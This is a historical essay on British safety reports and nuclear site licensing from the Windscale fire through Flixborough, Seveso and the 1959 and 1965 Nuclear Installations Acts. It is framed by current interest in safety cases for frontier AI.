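# UK nuclear licensing and chemical safety reports before Piper Alpha, and their place in AI writing on safety cases

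## What safety reports and safety cases are, and the accidents behind them

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an installation or system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator, which runs the installation and is legally responsible for its safety, writes the case, and a government regulator examines it. In July 1988, the oil platform Piper Alpha burned in the North Sea and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and British law then required them offshore. The offshore industry came to the idea late, as Wilkinson noted in *Safety Cases* (2002). Nuclear sites and large chemical works in Britain already had to explain their safety to a regulator. That earlier experience has drawn new interest since researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

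The chemical industry's equivalent was called a "safety report". The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, known as CIMAH, required certain chemical sites to write one describing their major accident hazards and how they controlled them. A major accident hazard is the potential for a large fire, explosion or toxic release that endangers people on or off the site. Wilkinson, an offshore safety manager in the Australian government, uses "safety case" for both documents because the fundamentals are the same, even though "report" suggests a description and "case" an argument. In each regime the operator has to work out what could go wrong and what prevents it, and write this down for a regulator to scrutinise. A company that lists its stock of chlorine, the ways the gas could escape and the valves and procedures that contain it has supplied most of an argument for safety.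 So "safety case" can serve as the general term, with "safety report" as the name of the chemical version.

The same term covers documents with different legal force. Some laws require the regulator to approve the document before the activity may begin or continue, while others require the operator only to submit it, without waiting for the regulator to accept it. In the kind of regime Wilkinson describes, an accepted case becomes binding, and an operator who departs from it commits an offence. A regulator that only receives the document may still have the power to stop a dangerous site, but it has to find the fault and act while the plant is running.

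Wilkinson argues that the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, which is sometimes the first time an operator has systematically examined how its installation is designed, built and run. One offshore operator, writing a case for a 1970s platform, found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is an anecdote from someone who worked with such regimes, and it doesn't show how often preparing a case reveals anything so important. Wilkinson also notes that some well-run installations have poor safety cases, and some poor installations have cases that make them look better than they are. Inspectors therefore still have to check the safety case against the plant itself.

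### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

Lawmakers who want safer workplaces can write prescriptive rules, which list the required precautions. Wilkinson gives the example of British regulations of 1965 on power presses, the machines that stamp and shape metal. Once the tools on a press had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule quickly, because they only need to find out whether the appointed person did the tests.

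Goal-setting rules set a required result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The Factories Act 1961 provided that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory had to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them, because the Act specified neither. The Act restated law from the early 1900s, so this approach was already decades old.

Prescriptive rules can suit machines such as power presses, which resemble one another and injure people in familiar ways. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause and suspects that active inspection mattered as much as the wording. Large chemical plants, however, are often one of a kind. The factory at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, which exploded in 1974, was the only one in the United Kingdom making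 caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Lawmakers could hardly have drafted a complete list of precautions for it in advance. The court of inquiry into the explosion also warned, in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), that once a plant meets the requirements of the day, people tend to regard it as absolutely safe and become less alert to risk.

A safety case regime combines the two approaches. The law sets a goal, the operator writes down its own detailed precautions for reaching it, and the regulator judges whether those precautions could work and then checks that people follow them. Wilkinson rejects the description of safety cases as self-regulation because, although the operator writes many of the rules, somebody outside the company has to be able to challenge them.

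British law usually requires operators to provide as much safety as is "reasonably practicable". This means they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra relief valve costs £100,000 and would prevent harm valued at £80,000 over the life of a plant. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the valve, but the British standard would normally require it, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the valve cost £10 million, the operator could leave it out. The phrase "reasonably practicable" doesn't set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so operators and inspectors can disagree about it, and a written case gives them a specific argument to examine.

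The wider law on workplace safety grew out of a 1972 report by a committee under Lord Robens. Its central principle was that those who create a risk must control it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed, and with it the Health and Safety Commission and its operating arm, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which became the British workplace safety regulator. Wilkinson traces a direct line from Robens to the safety reports of 1984, which makes sense because a company responsible for controlling its risks can reasonably be asked to show that it knows what they are. The Robens report came from a planned review rather than a response to a disaster, but accidents shaped the specific regimes for nuclear and chemical sites.

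### Windscale, Flixborough and Seveso

The Windscale works, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors, called piles, that turned uranium into plutonium for British atomic bombs. Each was a mass of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels, and air flowed through it and up a tall chimney to carry away the heat. Radiation stored energy in the graphite, known as Wigner energy, which the operators released from time to time by warming the pile. On 8 October 1957, during one such release, they heated Pile No. 1 a second time. Sir William Penney's official inquiry, as Nuclear Engineering International summarises it, found that they had done so too soon and too rapidly. Its most likely explanation was that the heat broke open one or more of the aluminium cans around the fuel, and that the exposed uranium oxidised and started the fire. Thomas Tuohy, the deputy general manager,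 looked into the pile and judged that about 120 channels were alight. The staff eventually put the fire out with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion. Meanwhile, radioactive material, including iodine-131, had escaped through the chimney filters and drifted over England and western Europe. The authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they poured away. Penney found no immediate damage to anyone's health. The operators had lacked adequate instruments for a tricky procedure, and their written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. No independent regulator checked whether the Authority's precautions were adequate.

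The historian Lorna Arnold, who studied the official papers three decades later, challenged Penney's account of the cause. She concluded that the precise origin of the fire was still unclear and that the government had been too quick to blame the men on duty. Penney had acknowledged that a lithium-magnesium cartridge, rather than the uranium fuel, might have failed first. On 8 November 1957 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament he was anxious to give the country "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he published a less technical white paper and kept Penney's full report secret. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he did so partly because he feared that the report's criticism of the Authority would shake confidence in the nuclear programme.

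The Windscale fire led to outside supervision. Parliament passed a licensing Act in 1959, and a nuclear inspectorate started work in 1960. It issued nuclear site licences, which were legally required to install or operate a nuclear installation, and attached binding licence conditions to them. One of its first principal inspectors was Ronald Gausden, who had managed the Windscale piles at the time of the fire and became Chief Nuclear Inspector in 1976.

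Flixborough had no comparable regulator. The company there, Nypro, passed large quantities of cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. In late March 1974 the fifth reactor developed a crack some six feet long, and managers decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a temporary pipe. The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches, so workers welded lengths of it into a dog-leg and fitted it between two flexible bellows. Nobody calculated whether the assembly would withstand the sideways forces on it or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no one left on the site had both the training to recognise the problem and the standing to insist on a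 solution. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded. The Department of Employment inquiry counted 28 dead and 36 injured on the site, with 18 of the deaths in the control room, and a preliminary survey found damage to 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been on site on a working day. Nypro had no rule that changes to the plant must meet the same standards of design and testing as the original.

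The official accounts differ slightly on testing. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* lists among the failings that no pressure test was done on the installed pipework. The court of inquiry recorded that Nypro did test the by-pass for leaks, using gas at up to 9 kg/cm². But the plant's safety valves opened only at 11 kg/cm², so the system could reach higher pressures than the test covered. The test also did not follow the British Standard's procedure of testing with liquid.

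The court's findings are mixed evidence on whether a safety report would have prevented the explosion. No one involved in designing the plant had imagined that a major disaster could happen in an instant. Having to write down the worst credible accident might have made them consider one, and perhaps move the control room. But the court also held that the plant as first built posed no unacceptable risk, and that the modification alone destroyed its integrity. A report written in 1972 and never updated would have described six sound reactors. To catch the by-pass, the company would have had to review its safety argument every time it altered the plant.

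Local authorities were supposed to license the storage of petroleum and similar liquids, but the Department of Employment inquiry also found that Nypro was storing far more than its licences covered. It held licences for 7,000 gallons of naphtha and 1,500 of gasoline, and was storing 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, 66,000 of naphtha and quantities of other flammable liquids. The missing licences had no effect on the explosion, but the inquiry called such an ineffective licensing system "clearly useless".

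On 27 June 1974, before the court had heard any evidence, the employment secretary announced an expert committee on the hazards of large plants (Hansard, 1974). The committee might later advise on licensing such plants. He said HSE had yet to be established, so Wilkinson is wrong to put the explosion shortly after HSE's creation. The committee's terms of reference excluded nuclear installations, which already had their own inspectorate, so the two regimes continued to develop separately.

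Another accident happened in Italy before the chemical rules were ready. The ICMESA factory, next to Seveso, near Milan, made trichlorophenol, a chemical used in herbicides and disinfectants. Marsh (2023), in *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release*, describes how the factory halted a batch for the weekend and the reactor then overheated. According to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, the batch was neither stirred nor cooled. At about 12:37 on Saturday 10 July 1976, a bursting disc (a plate that breaks to relieve excess pressure) ruptured, and a white cloud came out of the roof for about twenty minutes. It contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, in a quantity estimated at anywhere from a few hundred grams to 30 kilograms or more. The cloud killed nobody at the time, but *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that it contaminated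 an area with about 37,000 residents. The authorities had some 80,000 animals slaughtered. Doctors eventually recorded 193 cases of chloracne, a skin disease that left some people with permanent scars. The reactor had no automatic control system, and the company had not fitted the second vessel that the bursting disc's maker had recommended to catch toxic material.

It is less clear that the company could have foreseen the reaction itself. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that nobody at the time understood how enough heat had built up to set it off, although following the factory's own instructions would have left the batch in a less sensitive state. A safety report could still have shown that a toxic release, from whatever cause, would go straight into the open air, even though it could not have described the unknown mechanism.

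The failure to pass on information was plainer. According to the chronology in the United Nations University's *A moral paradox*, the mayor of Seveso learned of the dioxin only on 20 July, ten days after the release, from a television journalist. By the parent group's own account, one of its technical directors had told the factory about it on 14 July. Evacuation began on 26 July. *A moral paradox* also considers what would have happened if the factory had already submitted a safety report of the sort European law later required. The authorities would probably have identified the dioxin and moved people sooner, it argues, but the owners might have pointed to their compliance and resisted paying compensation, which in fact they offered quickly. Although no real case supports this thought experiment, it shows how an operator might later use a regulator's acceptance as a defence, a risk that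 enthusiasts for safety documents seldom consider.

*Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* says that Seveso in some ways affected continental opinion more than Flixborough did. In 1982 the European Community adopted Directive 82/501/EEC, known as the Seveso Directive (Eunews, 2026). The name is slightly misleading about the directive's origins, because Britain's expert committee had proposed a strategy for major hazards in 1976, and Wilkinson says these British ideas significantly influenced the directive. CIMAH then implemented the directive in British law.

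### Timeline, 1957 to 1992

Parliament legislated less than two years after Windscale. The regulations that required safety reports came ten years after Flixborough, and their offshore equivalent came four years after Piper Alpha.

| Date | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | Accident | Fire in Windscale Pile No. 1 |
| 1959 | Law | Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act introduces nuclear site licences |
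| 1960 | Regulator | The nuclear inspectorate starts work |
| 1965 | Law | Nuclear Installations Act consolidates the licensing rules |
| 1972 | Report | The Robens committee reports on health and safety at work |
| June 1974 | Accident | Explosion at Flixborough; the government announces an expert committee on major hazards |
| July 1974 | Law | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act |
| 1975 | Regulator | HSE starts work and takes in the nuclear inspectorate |
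| July 1976 | Accident | Dioxin release at Seveso |
| 1976 | Report | The expert committee, by now the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, publishes its first report |
| 1982 | Law | The European Community adopts the Seveso Directive |
| 1984 | Law | CIMAH requires safety reports from certain chemical sites |
| July 1988 | Accident | Fire on Piper Alpha |
| 1990 | Report | Lord Cullen publishes the findings of the Piper Alpha inquiry |
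| 1991 | Regulator | HSE takes over responsibility for offshore safety |
| 1992 | Law | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations |

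## Who needed a nuclear site licence and who was exempt

From 1 April 1960, a company or public body needed a licence from a minister to install or run a nuclear reactor on land in the United Kingdom. Government departments and the UK Atomic Energy Authority were exempt. The Authority ran Windscale, so the licensing law that followed the fire there did not apply to the site. The Windscale works remained unlicensed for about another decade, and the Authority's research sites remained unlicensed until 1990.

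### From the Penney inquiry to the 1959 Act

The Authority's chairman announced an internal inquiry, led by Penney, on 15 October 1957, and its committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October. According to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported to the chairman. Macmillan then asked Sir Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead three committees to work out the technical lessons of the fire and recommend how to fix weaknesses in the Authority's organisation. Hansard records that Macmillan told MPs the Authority itself had pointed out these weaknesses, and assured them that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations then being built for the electricity boards.

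By late January 1958, Fleck's committees had reported on the Authority's organisation and its health and safety arrangements. MPs quoted the health and safety report at length in a debate a year later (Hansard, 1959). The committee had found only about 90 people with honours degrees or equivalent qualifications working full time on health and safety across the Authority, and thought them "seriously overburdened". It recommended a national training centre. In its report, published in July 1958, the technical committee advised that Windscale's other pile could return to normal operation, with some changes of procedure, once the Authority had improved the instruments and released the stored Wigner energy (Hansard, 1958).

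The government had chosen a licensing system before that last report appeared. On 10 February 1958 Sir Ian Horobin, a junior minister at the Ministry of Power, announced that the government would legislate for licensing and inspection (Hansard, 1958). He was answering a question about reactors run by bodies other than the Authority, and he said the Authority's liability would not change.

It is unclear how much the Windscale fire had to do with the Act. Nuclear Engineering International treats it as the cause. Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP with connections among power station staff, complained in the Commons that ministers had published a nuclear power programme in 1955 but had not acted until Windscale prompted them. Horobin answered that the government had learned more since the first atomic energy law of 1946. The announcement came only four months after the fire, which supports Palmer on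 the timing. But the fire doesn't explain whom the law covered. Ministers started with the electricity boards, whereas they would have started with the Authority if their main aim had been to prevent another Windscale.

### Power stations and insurance

Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, introduced the bill in the House of Lords in November 1958. He pointed to the nuclear power stations that the electricity boards were building and to a research reactor that a private firm, Associated Electrical Industries, had just started at Aldermaston (Hansard, 1958). By February 1959 four stations were under construction, and the government expected to need 12 to 14 by the end of 1966 (Hansard, 1959). The Authority advised on the safety of the designs, but the government had played little direct part. Palmer asked what general directions it had given the Central Electricity Generating Board to limit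 the danger from a reactor breakdown. Horobin replied "None, Sir", but added that a formal code of practice was being drawn up and that licensing would follow (Hansard, 1958).

Sir Frank Soskice, for the Labour opposition, couldn't see why the country needed a new licence when the Atomic Energy Act 1946 already allowed a minister to forbid building atomic plant without permission. Horobin explained that no minister had made the order needed to bring this ban into effect. The government's lawyers also doubted whether a minister could change a licence under the 1946 Act after granting it, and they were almost certain that he could not use one to control a closed reactor. The new licence had to allow for changes, because experience with a running reactor may show that its original precautions were wrong, and it had to cover closed reactors, because they stay radioactive for years.

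The bill was also meant to settle who would pay for an accident. The Authority already had to compensate anyone its radioactivity injured, without limit and whether or not it had been negligent. The legal position of other reactor owners was uncertain. Under the bill they too would be liable without proof of negligence, but only up to £5 million for each accident, and they would have to hold insurance or other cover that satisfied the minister. Mills said claims from Windscale had come to less than £100,000.

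Several peers disliked the limit. Lord Wilmot of Selmeston suspected that the bill existed to let private users of atomic energy escape their liabilities, and Lord Silkin asked why there should be any limit. Mills replied that the nationalised electricity boards had to balance their accounts like businesses and could not operate with unlimited liability. In the Commons, Horobin was franker, explaining that the figure came from insurers, who had said they would cover £5 million for ten years, and that Parliament would have to deal with anything beyond that. Ministers had at first proposed to bar all claims after ten years. Wilmot objected that radiation injuries might take twenty years to appear, and by the time the bill reached the Commons the period was thirty years. Reginald Maudling, the minister who introduced the bill there, said that experts found a disaster costing more than £5 million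 inconceivable, though they could not guarantee that it was impossible. At the bill's last stage another MP, Harold Davies, mentioned American estimates of £200 million or more (Hansard, 1959).

Palmer called the bill a "reach-me-down commercial little Bill" because so much of it concerned compensation. He wanted it to be based entirely on prevention. Horobin insisted that safety was its main purpose, and after the committee stage Palmer conceded that he had been too harsh.

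### How a licence worked

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated the 1959 Act with later amendments. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, it is still the key legislation on licensing. Its early sections cover a site from licence application to closure.

Under Section 1, "no person other than the Authority shall use any site" to install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence. The ban did not cover reactors in ships, vehicles or aircraft. The minister could extend it by regulation to other installations, such as plants for processing or storing nuclear fuel.

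Ministers had contradicted each other about whether universities would need licences. Mills told the Lords that the bill was not meant for ordinary university research, but Horobin told the Commons that every reactor would need a licence, whatever its size or location. Horobin's version prevailed. In November 1960, Hansard (1960) reported that the minister had approved a licence for a research reactor at Queen Mary College in London. His advisers had told him that reactors of 10 to 100 kilowatts could safely go in built-up areas if their site, housing, design and operation met basic conditions.

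Under section 3 the applicant had to be a company or other corporate body, and it could not transfer its licence. The minister could order the applicant to notify local authorities, water undertakings, river authorities and fisheries committees. He then had to wait three months and consider what they said before granting the licence. Backbench MPs had pressed for this consultation while the 1959 bill was going through. It did not cover electricity boards' applications to build power stations, so it left out the largest reactors. Mills had said that for those reactors the public inquiry under the Electricity Acts could deal with objections about the landscape and similar matters, while the nuclear licence dealt only with whether the site was safe.

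The minister didn't have to consult the Authority either. Wilmot tried to make him do so in every case, and Silkin argued that a duty to consult was a healthy check on a minister. Mills accepted that he would need the Authority's advice at first. But in Hansard (1958) he predicted that the inspectors would come to know commercial reactors well while the Authority concentrated on research, and that they would eventually not need to ask it about familiar types of reactor.

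Most of the regulator's power came from section 4. When granting a licence, the minister had to attach whatever conditions he thought "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". These could cover the siting, design, construction, operation, maintenance and modification of the plant, as well as radiation monitoring, emergency plans and discharges. A regulator with this power could have required someone to check a change such as the by-pass pipe at Flixborough before the plant restarted. Neither section 3 nor section 4 required the applicant to write a safety case, but the minister could demand one through a condition.

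The minister could also add, change or cancel conditions at any time, in writing, which met the first of Horobin's complaints about the 1946 Act. Wilmot and Silkin had wanted the government to put each new licence before Parliament. Mills refused because the conditions would be highly technical and might need to be changed urgently. Silkin thought it undemocratic to leave so much to one minister. Parliament settled for a public list of licensed sites, with maps, which showed people where each site was but gave them no say in its conditions.

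The minister had to consider representations from workers' unions about the licence conditions, and the operator had to post the conditions where the people they affected could read them. A breach was a crime both for the operator and for "any person having duties upon the site" who had committed it. Soskice read the bill as making company directors criminally liable too, even one who had been in Australia at the time, and he thought this strictness was justified where lives were at stake. Horobin replied that the bill was less strict than that, and that neglectful directors would be liable but one who could not possibly have known of the breach would not.

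The maximum penalties in the 1965 Act were as follows.

| Offence | In a magistrates' court | On indictment, before a jury |
|---|---|---|
| Installing or operating a reactor without a licence (section 1) | £100, three months in prison, or both | £500, five years in prison, or both |
| Breaking a licence condition, or failing to post the conditions (section 4) | £100, three months in prison, or both | £500, five years in prison, or both |
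| Disobeying a safety direction after the licence has ended (section 5) | £50 for a first offence; afterwards £100, three months in prison, or both | £200, one year in prison, or both |
| Pulling down or defacing the posted conditions (section 4) | £5 | None |

The fines were small compared with the cost of a power station, so the prison terms and the risk of losing the licence must have mattered more to a large operator.

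Section 5 allowed the minister to revoke a licence at any time and listed no grounds he had to prove. The operator then lost permission to run the plant but remained responsible for the site until the minister gave notice that nothing on it was dangerously radioactive any longer, or until somebody else took out a licence for it. In the meantime, the minister could direct the operator to take precautions. These continuing duties applied to closed reactors, which the 1946 Act had failed to cover. HSE later took over the minister's role, and Hansard (1993) confirms that licences had no expiry date and that HSE could revoke them at any time.

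### The inspectorate and the first licences

Ministers promised an inspectorate before they knew who would staff it. Horobin told the Commons in February 1959 that the inspectors might have to come from the Authority. In July he announced that the chief inspector would be Major-General S. W. Joslin, an army engineer who had later worked for the Authority, and that Joslin's first job would be to find staff. Gausden, the former manager of the Windscale piles, was among the early recruits. In June 1960 ministers appointed a Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee, chaired by Fleck, whose members included Joslin and Sir John Cockcroft, the first director of the Authority's laboratory at Harwell (Hansard, 1960). The committee could raise safety concerns without waiting for a minister to ask.

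This reliance on the Authority had already worried supporters of the bill. The Conservative MP David Price quoted Brian Windeyer, the dean of a London medical school, who feared that the Authority's near-monopoly of expertise would make it "judge and jury". Price wanted a medical school or university to start a degree in health physics, the science of radiation protection, and expected the training to take at least two or three years. Palmer noted that the Minister of Power, who would issue the licences, was also the minister for the electricity industry and so "in the ultimate sense, an interested party". He proposed an independent nuclear safety council with its own staff, but the government kept the licensing power with the minister.

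British nuclear licensing began on 1 April 1960, when the 1959 Act came into force on a date the minister had announced in Hansard (1959). People often date it to 1965, as some AI papers do, because the Act still in use dates from that year. A licence for the power station at Bradwell in Essex took effect on the same day as the 1959 Act. That licence, the Ministry of Power's *Nuclear Site Licence* (1960), is dated March 1960 and cites the 1959 Act as its authority. It is numbered 4, which suggests that officials had prepared at least three others by then. Licence No. 8, the Ministry of Power's *Dungeness Nuclear Power Station* (1960), followed in July. The present regulator still holds both licences and published them in answer to an information request, in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Historic site licences and conditions* (2025). NDA Archives' *1960s* also gives 1960 as the year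 in which the first nuclear regulator was established. Section 5 of the 1965 Act refers back to the earlier system, since it required a court sentencing an operator for disobeying a direction to count earlier convictions under the 1959 Act.

The early licensing system also came too late for Joslin's inspectors to judge the plan for Bradwell before building began. The station was already under construction in November 1958 and started operating in 1962. By the time the licence took effect, the Generating Board had chosen the site and settled the basic design with the Authority's advice. The inspectors could still influence how the Board finished, tested and ran the reactors.

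### Why the Authority was exempt

Mills told the Lords that the Authority should be exempt because its work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need much closer day-to-day contact with it than with a commercial station. This would require a much larger inspectorate or delay the Authority's research. Inspectors would also have to know as much about advanced research as the Authority's own scientists. He added that an Act of 1954 already placed the Authority under an absolute duty to prevent injury from its radioactivity, and that it was carrying out Fleck's recommendations. Maudling also raised the point about expertise, asking *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards?"), and thought it "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about reactors. Government departments were exempt on constitutional grounds, because by convention one department did not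 license another. Maudling regarded a minister's duty to answer to Parliament as the proper safeguard.

The shortage of experts was the government's best argument. The Authority had only about 90 qualified health and safety staff, and an inspectorate large enough to supervise it would have had to take many of them away from the work it was supervising. The argument from experiments was weaker. It applied to Harwell, but the Windscale piles had been built to produce plutonium. The Authority also ran Calder Hall in Cumberland, which used the same type of gas-cooled reactor as the new power stations that needed licences. The absolute duty to prevent injury was already in force when Pile No. 1 caught fire.

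Alfred Robens, who as Lord Robens would later chair the 1972 committee on workplace safety, suggested a compromise. He accepted that it might be right to exempt government bodies from licensing, but he wanted inspectors to visit every reactor in the country, as they already did with boilers in government buildings. Outside inspectors would then have had access to Windscale but no veto over its research, though the plan would still have required more inspectors than anyone knew how to find.

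Few other MPs attacked the exemption directly. Much of the Labour criticism targeted private companies. Roy Mason, the MP for Barnsley, doubted that they could match the state's safety standards, and later credited the industry's good record to an Authority under complete state control. Horobin retorted that people in Barnsley did not care "whether the danger comes from A.E.A. or a private installation". He was defending private reactors, but his argument equally supports licensing the Authority.

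### Oversight of the exempt sites

Until licensing reached them, the Authority's sites depended mainly on its own Safety Branch, which it was strengthening on Fleck's advice in July 1958, according to Hansard (1958). Mills said that the prime minister would also direct the Authority to keep the licensing department informed and to follow its codes of practice "so far as practicable", which left the Authority considerable room to decide what was practicable. Outsiders had firmer control over waste, because the Authority needed permission from the housing and agriculture ministers to discharge it, and government departments tested for radioactivity around nuclear sites. Section 8 of the 1965 Act made the Authority liable as though it held a licence, but there was no licence to revoke and there were no conditions for an inspector to enforce. Under section 2, the Authority could also issue the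 permits that other organisations needed to extract plutonium or enrich uranium for research.

The exemption ended in stages. The production and reprocessing works at Windscale came under licensing when the government moved the Authority's fuel business into a new company, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting a talk by the chief inspector Laurence Williams, puts this in 1970, but the Act of Parliament that transferred the business dates from 1971, which is the more likely year. The refuelling of nuclear submarines at the naval dockyards came under the inspectorate in 1987, when the government hired contractors to run the dockyards. In both cases the plants needed a licence because the legal identity of the operator had changed, although the hazard was much the same as before.

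The Authority's remaining sites were exempt until 1990, when the government made regulations that deleted the words "other than the Authority" from section 1 of the 1965 Act. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspectorate licensed all the Authority's sites that year, 33 years after the fire. The atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield remained exempt until 1997.

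## What nuclear safety documents contained and how inspectors judged them

The regulator, not the Nuclear Installations Act, required a safety case. It put the requirement into licence conditions and expected a written justification before it let a reactor start. The regulator wrote these conditions and could ask for more without going back to Parliament, although *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017) describes them as part of the Act.

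By 1998 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) attached the same standard conditions to every licence. These had evolved over the years, according to HSE's *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), so their wording is poor evidence of what the Bradwell licence required in 1960. It is also uncertain when nuclear engineers began using the term "safety case". In 1998 the main documents were still titled "reports", as the chemical ones were. The operator of a new station wrote a pre-construction safety report, a pre-operational safety report and a station safety report, and "safety case" meant the whole body of documents.

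### Licence conditions on safety cases

Eight of the 36 current licence conditions deal with documents that justify safety. The table is based on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors.

| Condition | Subject | What the operator must have |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Safety documentation | Adequate arrangements for producing safety cases |
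| 15 | Periodic review | Adequate arrangements for reviewing and reassessing them |
| 19 | Building or installing new plant | Adequate documentation to justify safety |
| 20 | Changing the design of plant under construction | Adequate documentation to justify safety |
| 21 | Commissioning | Adequate documentation to justify safety |
| 22 | Modifying existing plant or experimenting on it | Adequate documentation to justify safety |
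| 23 | Operating rules | An adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety |
| 35 | Decommissioning | Adequate documentation to justify safety |

Most of the 36 conditions set goals. They require the operator to make adequate arrangements for a given matter, put them in writing and keep records showing that it follows them. HSE took the same approach to staffing when nuclear companies were cutting jobs in the 1990s. It declined to set a minimum number of staff. Each company had to show that its cuts would not harm safety, and inspectors judged whether it had done so. Such a rule can fit any station, but "adequate" has no fixed meaning, so the result depends heavily on the inspector's judgment.

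HSE had two main ways to hold an operator to its documents. The operator needed HSE's permission, which the licence called a "consent", before carrying out certain activities. HSE could also approve the operator's written arrangements, which the operator then could not change without HSE's agreement. Ignoring either requirement was a criminal offence.

### A power station from design to restart

According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company planning a new power station in the late 1990s typically first had to show that its plant would be safe, that it could manage the site and that it could deal with whatever remained there after closure. If HSE was not satisfied, it refused the licence and the company could not build.

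Next, the company wrote safety guidelines for the design. HSE had to accept these before it would consider a safety case for the design. The company then submitted its case in parts, as each part of the design became firm enough to assess. Inspectors discussed the submissions with the company and could withhold acceptance until it had done more analysis or changed the design.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) notes that an early safety case is mostly a statement of intent, with claims and principles, and that the detailed evidence comes later. Waiting for that evidence carries a risk for the regulator, because it is harder to refuse an operator that has already spent heavily on construction. Under current practice, the operator agrees a schedule of submissions with the regulator, each supporting a request for permission to carry out a particular activity. Under ONR's guide, a satisfactory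 case should be in place before construction starts, and again before commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Even the first version should outline how the plant will eventually be dismantled.

The pre-operational report comes before the reactor runs. Staff at some nuclear plants, especially those that process fuel, can do much of the testing with non-radioactive materials and so find faults while they are still harmless. The safety case for an operating plant has to identify the limits within which the plant is safe, such as a maximum temperature, and the maintenance that keeps it safe. These limits become operating rules.

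An operator that wants to change a working plant has to justify the change under condition 22. This includes temporary changes, for which the operator may write a supplement that permits work outside the normal rules for a limited period.

Every two or three years, the operator had to shut each reactor down for maintenance and inspection, and it needed HSE's consent to start it again. Inspectors looked at the maintenance programme, the station's performance since the last restart and the safety case. They gave consent only when they were confident that the reactor would be safe until its next shutdown. HSE described withholding this consent as its main form of enforcement in practice. It had also prosecuted operators and served improvement notices (formal orders to put a breach right) at several sites, but by 1998 it had never revoked a licence. HSE could withhold consent without proving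 that a reactor was dangerous, because the operator had to persuade inspectors that it was safe, and the reactor earned no money while it was shut down.

Inspectors assessed what HSE considered the key safety issues, and HSE expected the operator to carry out its own detailed assessment of the rest. The inspectors were engineers and scientists, generally with at least a good honours degree, whose specialisms ranged from metallurgy to ergonomics. HSE recovered the cost of their work from the operators. Inspectors exerted much of their influence informally, by discussing problems with the operator, and used formal powers only when they needed to. HSE had issued notes for applicants, but there were no formal rules for the licensing process. This flexibility probably made technical problems easier to settle, but it also meant that outsiders could see little of how decisions were made.

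### What a safety case argued

A modern safety case has to explain why the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator to support each claim with an argument and each argument with evidence. For example, an operator that claims a pump will always be available has to explain why, perhaps because a second pump has a separate power supply, and then produce test results for both pumps. The regulator does not prescribe the format.

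An argument of this kind can cover failures whose cause nobody predicted. In the late 1990s, engineers worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and break down. The Health and Safety Executive reasoned that existing safety cases already dealt with the failure of each piece of equipment, so a failure caused by a date should be no worse than one with any other cause. It made an exception for a single cause that disabled several systems at once, because a case that treats failures as independent would then be wrong. Operators therefore had to search for equipment that depended on dates.

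The safety argument also depended on the type of reactor. Britain's gas-cooled reactors had no outer containment building to trap radioactive material. Their designers argued that if a reactor lost its coolant in any of the accidents they had planned for, little of the fuel would fail and the plant itself would retain most of the radioactivity. A comparable accident in a pressurised water reactor would damage much more of the fuel, so that type has to have a containment building.

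### Inspection in the 1960s

Not all of this sequence applies to the first decade of licensing, which began after Bradwell's design was settled. But the inspectors soon produced their own technical work. In October 1962 the Ministry of Power published an inspectorate report on controlling the temperature of Magnox reactors, the first generation of British power reactors. Critchley's doctoral thesis on rare nuclear accidents, *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (1984), includes a revised version.

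Towards the end of the decade, the Magnox reactors developed a fault their designers had not expected. Some of the steel in their nuts, bolts and washers was oxidising quickly in the hot carbon dioxide coolant. The oxide took up more room than the metal and stretched the bolts, which often broke after lengthening by less than 2%. After a major investigation, the stations lowered the temperature of the gas leaving the reactor to below 370°C, although the later designs had allowed for more than 400°C. Each station also began an annual inspection and assessment. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the oxidation never became a significant safety problem again.

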